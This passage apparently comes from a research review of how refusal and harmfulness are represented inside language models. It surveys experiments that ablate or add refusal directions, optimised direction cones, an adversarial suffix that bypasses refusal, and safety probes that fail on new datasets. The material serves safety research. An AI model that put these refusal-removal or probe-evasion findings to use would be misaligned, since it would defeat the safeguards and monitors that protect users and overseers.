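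Most of the safety directions described so far come from data of this kind. Some of the multimodal defences also drop the harmful prompts that the model answered, which makes harm and refusal coincide completely. Separating the two requires holding one label fixed. Wei and colleagues compared refused with answered requests that were all harmful, which mainly isolates refusal. Comparing harmful with harmless requests that the model answered would mainly isolate harm. The separation is still unlikely to be perfect, because the refused requests may be more blatantly harmful than the answered ones.

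Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. A "safety" direction may therefore transfer to new data because of its refusal component, even if its harmfulness component fits that data poorly.

### Newer models and reasoning models

*Behavior Beyond Text* also repeated the two interventions, with less success. Gupta and colleagues wrote requests set in finance, healthcare, education and law, fitted a direction on them, and measured refusal with and without the intervention.

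| Model | Refusal of harmful requests, before → after ablation | Refusal of harmless requests, before → after addition | Layers passing the side-effect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% | 4 of 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0 of 17 |
| Command-R-7B | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41%, with half the outputs garbled | 8 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100%, with an adjusted direction | 0% → 1% | 0 of 32 |
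| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% | 11 of 41 |

Ablation made two of the models refuse more. This is not clearly a failed replication, because Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the two class averages were furthest apart, without requiring that the direction control refusal. Their layers were 81 to 84% of the way through the models, just inside the region that Arditi and colleagues had excluded. Only Command-R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check for side effects on harmless prompts. Other layers in Qwen and Llama passed, and a direction from one of them might have worked better. No layer in the range passed in Mistral or Gemma.

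A control that ablated a random direction left refusal almost unchanged in all five models, so removing an arbitrary direction isn't enough to reduce it. But in Llama, another control that ablated the direction of the average activation cut refusal from 69% to 34%, a much larger drop than ablating the fitted direction produced, so a fall in refusal after ablation doesn't by itself show that the direction represented refusal.

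The same experiment directly measured how constant the direction is. The researchers gave the models tools, such as a function for placing trades or retrieving patient records, and fitted the direction again. The new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.80 with the text-only direction in three models, but only 0.39 in Command-R and 0.21 in Llama. So claim (d) can hold approximately in one model and largely fail in another, even with the same prompts and procedure.

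Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Later tokens can draw on that text, so refusal depends on it as well as on the activations that a researcher steers. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. The new chain of thought retained 48% of that effect after they switched steering off.

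*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) likewise finds that one direction captures refusal less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Ablating the direction still increased harmful answers, but it also noticeably reduced general ability. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal developed gradually over the chain of thought, so a direction extracted just before the chain of thought begins might capture only part of the decision. These results support a weaker form of claim (c), in which the direction influences refusal but so does the text the model has already produced.

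### Do base models already have these directions?

A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. If it already has refusal directions, it learned them from ordinary text, and during safety training it only learns to use them. To look for evidence of this, Arditi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations from four base models and the refusal directions of their chat versions. The similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models.

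Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted a refusal direction on the base model and used it on the trained versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction had very low cosine similarity with those fitted on the trained versions. Ablating the chat model's own direction reduced its refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Adding the chat model's own direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 0% to 100%, while adding the base model's direction raised it only to 8%. In an intermediate version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), adding the base model's direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but ablating it had no effect.

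These results are compatible. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by (1, 5) in the base model, and the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0). The cosine is only 0.2, but if the first coordinate varies little within each class, the chat direction will still separate the base model's prompts. Claim (a) requires only that a direction separate the classes, which is much weaker than requiring it to be the main difference between them. Du and colleagues also selected the most effective layer and token for each direction, and if these differed between models, the cosine could be lower still.

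Features learned from a base model come close to reproducing the chat model's refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into sums of learned features. The reconstruction from features learned on a base Gemma model had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the chat model's refusal direction, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat data. This suggests that most of the features needed to build the refusal direction exist before safety training, though they may not yet be combined into a single direction that controls refusal.

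Du and colleagues fitted a direction that separates true from false statements. The direction fitted on the base model worked about as well in the post-trained models as the directions fitted on those models. Post-training therefore doesn't rotate every direction, so the change in the refusal direction probably reflects what post-training teaches.

### How training shapes the refusal direction

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse: training on example answers, training on example answers preceded by written reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation, which rewards a good answer over a bad one. All three moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In every model, the directions from plain examples and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning.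 Training on reasoning also spread the separation more gradually across the layers in the Llama and Qwen models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because preference optimisation used about 11,000 prompts and plain fine-tuning 20,000. Still, the results make it doubtful that there is one natural refusal direction for training to find.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes a reason why refusal might gather along one direction at all. Consider a training example in which the correct answer to a harmful request begins with the word r. At the final layer, the step that most quickly makes r more likely is

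h⁺ = h + γ(w_r − w̄)

where γ is the step size, w_r is the output vector for r, and w̄ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", w_r is the same for requests about bombs, fraud and stalking, and all of them get a push in a similar direction.

To measure the concentration, Labunets uses stable rank. For a set of vectors, this is their total squared length divided by the part that lies along their strongest common direction, so it equals 1 if they all lie on one line. For the target words at the start of the refusals, it works out to

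stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with the same word, and 4 if four openings are equally common. More varied openings should also spread out the changes in activations. Experiments on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, support this prediction, since more variety went with higher stable rank and with refusals that were harder to remove by ablating one direction. However, training changes the model's weights, not its activations directly, and the resulting shifts only partly matched the refusal direction.

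If the explanation extends to larger models, a refusal direction could stay the same across topics because developers trained the model to refuse requests on all of them in the same words. Claim (d) would then hold for refusal even if the model had no single direction for harm.

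## Is safety one direction, several, or something curved?

A difference in means always gives one vector, so experiments that use it can't rule out other refusal directions. Researchers have searched for more directions and compared directions fitted on different kinds of refusal. They have also asked whether models might encode harm in a way that no direction captures.

### Finding refusal directions by optimisation

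Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, let gradient descent choose the direction. They start from a random vector r and, without changing the model's weights, measure three things:

- L_ablate: how unlikely the model is to give a harmful answer to a harmful request when they ablate r
- L_add: how unlikely it is to refuse a harmless request when they add r
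- L_retain: how much ablating r changes its answers to harmless requests

They then adjust r slightly to reduce a weighted sum of the three,

loss = a L_ablate + b L_add + c L_retain

rescale r to length 1, and repeat. The target answers are the openings that the model itself produces when they ablate or add its difference-in-means direction. The search thus aims for the same behaviour as the older method but is free to reach it with another vector.

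In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and subtracting it worked better on average. Using the optimised direction also reduced the damage to TruthfulQA scores by about 40%. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on that test therefore came from their choice of vector rather than from the loss of refusal.

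### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of working directions. They looked for vectors b₁ to b_N, each of length 1 and all at right angles, such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. With N = 2, it is a quarter of a plane. The λs can't be negative because the reverse of a refusal direction would work against refusal. At each step, the search draws random directions from the cone, computes the same loss for them and for the b vectors, adjusts the b vectors, and restores the right angles between them.

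To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although more of the sampled directions had little effect as the dimension rose. Within the Qwen2.5 family, cone quality fell faster with dimension in the smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, they tried a few directions from a four-dimensional cone on each prompt and kept the best result. This overcame more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of answers with one direction, apparently because different directions work on different prompts.

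Finding a cone doesn't by itself rule out a single axis. Suppose refusal depended only on the first of two coordinates. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding any positive mixture of them raises the first coordinate, so steering would reveal a two-dimensional cone. Ablation is a stricter test of whether there is a single axis. Of five directions at right angles to each other, at least one must have a squared cosine of no more than 0.2 with the axis. Ablating that direction from an activation that lay along the axis would remove at most a fifth of the refusal signal. But real activations have other large components, and ablation can change the refusal signal through those too.

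### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

If directions a and b are orthogonal, ablating a leaves the component along b unchanged at that point in the model. But later layers compute with the altered activation, and what they add may change that component. Wollschläger and colleagues forced a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference in means, and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

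They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions a and b satisfy it if, at every layer in question,

cos(h, b) = cos(h after ablating a, b)

and the same holds with a and b exchanged. To find such directions, they added a penalty to the loss for any change in these cosines. They found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another, and ablating each one alone defeated refusal more often than ablating a random vector. The later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together defeated more refusals, and four or more together outperformed the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

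This is the best evidence against a single axis, because the extra directions reduce refusal without weakening the original one. Text in the prompt can also suppress the first independent direction. An optimised suffix that did so bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction. However, the penalty used to enforce independence applied only at the last token of the prompt, so ablation could still affect refusal through other tokens. All the searches also used the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden further mechanisms.

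### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as when the user forgot to attach a file. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate direction for each of 11 categories from four datasets. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests for things the model can't do, including "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person with a body. Two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last comes from XSTest. Each direction is the difference between the averages of 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

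In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13. Clustering separated the safety categories from the non-safety ones, regardless of which dataset they came from. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions fitted on different random samples from the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

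The typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is weaker evidence of a shared refusal component than it seems, because all the categories except XSTest used the same harmless prompts, so their directions start from roughly the same safe average. If the safe average and two category averages formed an equilateral triangle, the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 even without a common refusal signal. The XSTest direction, which has its own harmless prompts, had cosines of only −0.06 to 0.24 with the four non-safety directions, but 0.39 to 0.72 with the safety directions.

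Another of their comparisons is some evidence against a single refusal axis. It used two directions, one from answered harmless prompts to wrongly refused harmless prompts, and the other from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful prompts. Both run from answered to refused prompts, so a dominant refusal axis should have made them similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.1.

### The same effect from different directions?

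Joad and colleagues nevertheless report that steering along any of the 11 directions has nearly the same effect. They tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A selection of their results for Gemma shows the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused:

| Direction fitted on | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
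| General safety | 95%, 25% | 97%, 59% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Humanizing requests | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |
| Unsupported requests | 89%, 22% | 91%, 38% | 95%, 69% | 99%, 96% |

At strength 100, the directions look alike because the model refuses almost everything. At intermediate strengths they differ. The general safety direction reached 95% refusal of harmful prompts with 25% over-refusal, while the direction for unsupported requests reached the same level only with 69%. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had hardly any effect even at the highest strength. "Nearly identical" is thus too strong, although almost every direction could make the models refuse. (The starting point is unclear. By design, unsteered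 Gemma refuses half of the harmless prompts, and a weak push towards refusal shouldn't lower that to a quarter. It is safer to compare the directions with one another than with the unsteered model.)

The directions also changed how the models refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal, but when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand. A second language model sorted the refusals by stated reason. Gemma cited its limitations in all the refusals from the humanizing direction and treated the request as unclear in 76% of those from the incomplete-request direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where even the humanizing direction mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

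### What survives ablation

Ablating a safety direction removed nearly all of Gemma's refusals in the safety categories, but 34 to 45% of its refusals of incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests survived. So more than half of the non-safety refusals also depended on the safety direction, and something else could produce the rest. Some non-safety refusals also survived in Llama and Qwen, but the researchers had selected the test prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, so the percentages aren't comparable across models.

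When Joad and colleagues instead ablated each category's own direction and tested the effect on prompts from all 11 categories, no direction reversed more than 14% of Gemma's refusals. A direction fitted on a mixture of all categories reversed 81%, and they conclude from this contrast that refusals share a common core. Their detailed results support a more cautious reading, because the 81% comes from the best of five runs that drew on short questions with crisp refusals. Directions fitted on prompts drawn evenly from every category reversed only 46% on average.

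Mixing categories wasn't necessary either. A direction fitted on 32 selected refusals from WildGuardMix alone reversed 76%, while the general safety direction, from the same dataset, reversed 2%. The choice of prompts within a dataset can evidently matter more than the variety of categories. A failed ablation therefore doesn't show that a category has its own mechanism, because the researcher may have fitted a poor direction.

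### Looking for a shared core with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break down the activations for each token into a sum of a few learned feature directions. Researchers can look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer.

For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering along the average of the top ten features also made the models refuse, while steering along random features had much weaker effects. Sums of the top-ranked features closely matched the original category directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

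They also compared the top 1,000 features of each category and report that between 878 and 893 of them, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. That can't be right, because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787. The pairwise overlaps are far above the 61 features that two random lists would share, but they probably overstate how much the categories have in common. Few features are active on any token, so a list of 1,000 from so few prompts may include many that were never active. If the ranking always breaks ties between inactive features in the same way, the same ones would appear in every list.

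Seven features that ranked near the top across datasets are better evidence. A language model labelled one of them "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on requests that the model lacked the ability to fulfil. The feature may represent something general about requests that should be declined, but the labels may also be unreliable.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

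In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the weakness of using a shared pool of harmless prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. One prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. Another asks for something the model shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private number. The other two are controls, minimally edited versions of these prompts that the model can answer. Each direction is the average difference between one type of refused prompt and its controls, so the two directions don't share a safe average.

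In six models, three standard and three with extra refusal training, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions reached 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Even allowing for that choice of layer, this is good evidence that the directions share a component. The researchers also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between the two. This figure can be calculated from the cosine as √((1 + cosine)/2), so it isn't separate evidence, and it would be 0.71 even for directions at right angles.

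The two kinds of refusal still differed when the researchers used linear probes:

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 80–86% | 82–86% |

Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the common component. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect invented names, which separates its own classes very well but is useless for the others. The results are accuracies, so a misplaced threshold could also explain some of the loss.

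They propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The component specific to knowledge refusals stayed close to zero through most layers and separated the two kinds of refusal only near the end. The researchers didn't rescale the differences they projected, and activations usually grow longer with depth, which would exaggerate this pattern. The words that the final-layer directions favour still fit the proposal. The common direction promotes "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Adding the directions generally increased refusal, though much less in Gemma than in Llama.

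### The objection from overlapping subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety has no region of its own. Most of their evidence concerns the model's weights. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and find the directions that account for most of the difference. They then train the safety-trained model further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and keep only the part of the resulting weight change that lies along those directions.

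The main directions carried similar shares of the harmful and useful changes, whereas directions specific to safety should carry more of the harmful one. Keeping them made both useful and harmful training more effective than keeping random directions did. Removing them from the change produced by training on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. The changes from harmful and safety training were also never the pair with the most similar main directions, though they should have been if both acted on a common safety region.

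The results are clearer in some models than in others. In Llama 2 7B, keeping the most important half of the directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, while keeping a random half preserved 21%. For mathematical ability, the shares were 60% and 50%. The most important directions seem somewhat selective for safety, although they clearly matter for other things too.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with those on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. For each set, they found the directions that account for most of the activations' size, then measured how much these directions overlap between sets. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. From this and the weight experiments, they conclude that safety "is not linearly separable".

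The overlap measure can't support that conclusion. Suppose harmless prompts have activations (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and harmful ones have (10, 1) and (−10, 1). The main direction of both sets is the first axis, so the overlap is complete, yet the second coordinate separates the two sets perfectly. A safety direction can account for little of the total activation and still separate the classes or control what the model does.

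In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues describe their findings as compatible with steering. They accept that a fixed model has directions that strongly influence refusal, but they reject the idea of a stable subspace that encodes only safety, survives further training, and can be edited without affecting other abilities. Their weight experiments are evidence against such a subspace, which some methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning rely on.

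### Could harm have a curved representation?

A model could also encode harm so that no single direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no straight line separates the classes. The product of the two coordinates does separate them, because it is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones.

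In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that interventions can't faithfully remove a harmful concept from such a representation. In the linear case, earlier work had shown how to edit activations so that no linear probe can recover a concept, while changing them as little as possible. For the general case, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem with these assumptions:

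- The activation X carries some information about the concept Z.
- An edit r(X) counts as successful only if it is statistically independent of Z, so that no classifier of any kind can recover the concept.
- The cost of an edit is the average squared distance between r(X) and X.

They conclude that any successful edit does more damage than replacing every activation with the overall average, unless that edit also makes every activation the same. If so, perfect erasure would never be better than deleting all the information in the activations.

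The four-point example shows that the theorem is false as stated. If all four points are equally likely, setting the second coordinate to zero erases the concept, because the first coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability for both harmful and harmless prompts. The average cost is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every activation with (0, 0). The proof wrongly treats r(X) and X as independent given Z, but in the example they still share the first coordinate. Useful information can therefore survive perfect erasure if it is independent of the concept.

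General non-linear concept erasure "remains an open challenge", according to *MUtE* (2026). In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) could hide a concept from a chosen type of non-linear classifier, but other types recovered it. If models encoded harm non-linearly, ablating a direction could leave information about it behind.

The evidence for a curved boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts is weak. Yang and colleagues trained small edits to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to make it refuse. With one method, plain illegal requests succeeded 2.5% of the time, but jailbreaks succeeded 45% of the time on average. Training on answers that first identify the harmful concept reduced the figure for jailbreaks to 10%. The researchers attribute the original failure to a curved boundary, which they see in two-dimensional plots of the activations. But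 classes that look entangled in two dimensions may be easy to separate with a flat boundary in the thousands of dimensions of the full activations. The edits may also have failed because jailbreaks differ from the training prompts. That would be a failure of constancy, claim (d), and wouldn't require curvature. Comparing linear and non-linear probes on the same held-out prompts would better distinguish the two explanations.

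### Which form of the conjecture survives?

Refusal no longer seems to have a unique direction. The independent directions are the strongest evidence against one, and the refusals that survive ablation are further evidence. A low-dimensional region fits the evidence better, though some directions in it probably matter much more than others, since ablating one well-chosen direction still removes most refusals of blunt harmful requests, and knowledge and safety refusals share a large component. The number of dimensions is uncertain because the figure of five comes from one search method and one set of target answers. This account also applies more to refusal than to harmfulness, for which nobody has yet run a comparable search.

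The claim that these directions share an effect on behaviour is only partly true. Many directions can cause refusal, but they differ in how much over-refusal they cause and in the reasons the model gives, and they differ even more when ablated. All 11 category directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything when added at full strength, yet none reversed more than 14% of its refusals when removed. A region would explain this asymmetry, because pushing along any direction in it can trigger refusal, while removing one direction leaves the others in place. Whether a direction steers a model towards refusal is therefore a poor predictor of whether ablating it will stop the model from refusing.

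## Can a probe trained on one dataset recognise harmful requests in another?

If a model had a single direction for harm, a probe trained to find it on one dataset should recognise harmful requests in any other. Researchers usually test probes on held-out prompts from the training datasets, where they often report near-perfect results. Results on other datasets are worse, sometimes far worse.

### Near-perfect probes that miss almost everything

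Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The researchers then tested the probes on two other harmful datasets and on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions much like Alpaca. These are some of the accuracies:

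| Model and harmful training set | Same sources | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 84.0% |

The HarmBench and AdvBench columns show the share of harmful prompts that each probe caught. The Qwen probe in the last row was the best of the 14 probes trained. Larger models didn't help, and probes on Llama 3.1 70B caught fewer harmful prompts than those on the 8B version.

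All these accuracies use the threshold learned in training, so a misplaced threshold could explain much of the collapse in accuracy. In the worst case, though, no threshold would have separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones completely. The first Gemma probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so about a tenth of the harmless prompts scored higher than every harmful one.

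The choice of layer doesn't explain the failure. Wang and colleagues repeated one of the tests on the first, middle and last layers of three models, and the probes detected between 23% and 46% of the requests in AdvBench. Results were similar for base and chat models.

### What the probes had learned

The probes may have learned to recognise the wording of their training sets. To test how much can be predicted from wording alone, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Most of these were more than 95% accurate on data similar to their training sets. Probes on a model's first layer, where it has hardly begun to process the prompt, were 94 to 98% accurate. So the probes could have succeeded without any representation of harm, although this doesn't prove that they did.

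A second experiment tested that more directly. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should call the new prompts safe. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their phrasing as well. The table shows how often probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca gave the right answer:

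| Model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes still classified about three-quarters of the harmless prompts as harmful until their phrasing changed. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network made little difference to the results in the middle column, so the problem wasn't a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts that a linear probe couldn't fit. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which suggests they also relied on alarming words.

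The experiment did not include harmful prompts with new phrasing, so the results in the last column could mean that the probes classify anything unfamiliar as safe, which is roughly what they did with HarmBench. The results in the middle column are harder to dismiss.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probing itself is prone to picking up superficial patterns, but the training data explains their results at least as well. In AdvBench and Alpaca, phrasing and harm vary together, so a probe isn't penalised during training for relying on phrasing. The activations could still contain a good direction for harm that training on these datasets wouldn't necessarily find. In the paper's two-dimensional plots, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites cluster together, but as with the jailbreak plots described earlier, the classes could still be separate in other dimensions.

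Some information about harm must be available in the models. When the researchers asked three of them whether prompts were safe, all three answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset, including HarmBench.

### Testing on prompts that share the same words

A fairer test needs safe and unsafe prompts with similar vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) therefore trained probes on XSTest, using four base models. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data, such as questions that use "kill" in a harmless sense and their unsafe contrasts.

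The probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73. On average, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so they must have used information in the activations that simple text statistics don't capture.

Tsatsos then trained each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested it on 2,474 others: 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 alarming but harmless ones from OR-Bench, plus 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The OR-Bench AUCs below measure how well each probe separates the toxic prompts from the alarming but harmless ones.

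| Base model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The text-only classifier also did better than chance on OR-Bench, scoring 0.64 against 0.5, so surface cues transfer too. The right baseline for the probes is therefore 0.64, which they beat by amounts ranging from 0.20 in the largest model to only 0.03 in Llama. Some apparent errors may be mislabelled prompts, since the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation.

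Measured transfer depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with Alpaca instructions, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.94 and flagged no more than 3% of the Alpaca instructions. Transfer would have looked excellent if Alpaca had been the only harmless set.

Thresholds transferred poorly from XSTest to OR-Bench. A threshold that flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts flagged only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Overfitting may exaggerate this gap, because the probes were apparently trained on those same XSTest prompts.

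### Removing the surface cues from the training data

If surface cues are the problem, researchers can try to build training sets without them. Wu and Wei (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets, and that probes on some of them get close to their best performance with 32 labelled examples. They built six new datasets from pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair starts with a request for a home printer that can produce passable "twenty pound" notes. Replacing "twenty pound" with "stage money" makes the request harmless. They also tracked words that kept appearing under one label, and used them under the other label in later pairs.

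They trained probes on 20 base models, with up to a million labels per dataset. The error, defined as 1 − AUC, approximately followed

error = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a fitted constant. With no labels, the error is 0.5, and with many it approaches a floor F, which falls as a power of N. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, a probe that reads every layer needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway to the floor in a model with half a billion parameters, and 240 in one with 72 billion.

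This formula applies to new prompts from the same dataset, so it doesn't predict transfer. But it suggests that the few hundred prompts typically used to find a safety direction may be too few for a small model once the easy cues are gone.

### Using a probe on a successor model

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works after that model is trained further. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

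A rotation can have so little effect because a probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weights. If the two classes form equally spread, bell-shaped clouds of scores, with averages d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For round clouds, rotating the safety direction by an angle θ away from the probe multiplies d′ by cos θ. With θ = 30°, that is a factor of 0.87, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The actual loss can be smaller still if activations rotate partly into directions in which prompts barely vary. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, while the angles predicted 82 to 86%.

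Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the reasoning models, these rotated about as much as the safety direction.

The threshold was less stable than the ranking even here. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of the alarming but harmless prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the reasoning models. The prompts and probes were identical, so differences between datasets can't explain the shift.

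### Holding out one dataset at a time

Training on many datasets should make it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of one. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) combined 29 datasets containing 168,440 prompts in total. The harmful prompts include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those a model already has. The researchers trained five kinds of probe on 28 datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this until every dataset had been held out once. This procedure comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026).

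Only the seven datasets that contain both classes have an AUC. The best probe averaged 0.918 on them. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight most. A linear probe on the last token averaged 0.814, but reached 0.998 when every dataset was represented in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports 0.912 for probes on activations, which is similar to the best probe's average.

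The averages hide large differences between datasets. This table shows the share of prompts classified correctly at a fixed threshold for two of the probes. The second, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of only the last one.

| Held-out dataset | Linear, last token | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 43.0% | 68.2% |
| InjecAgent (attacks through tools) | 100.0% | 6.6% |
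| Alpaca (harmless) | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| xLAM (harmless tool use) | 7.3% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT (harmless conversations with tools) | 0.4% | 2.9% |

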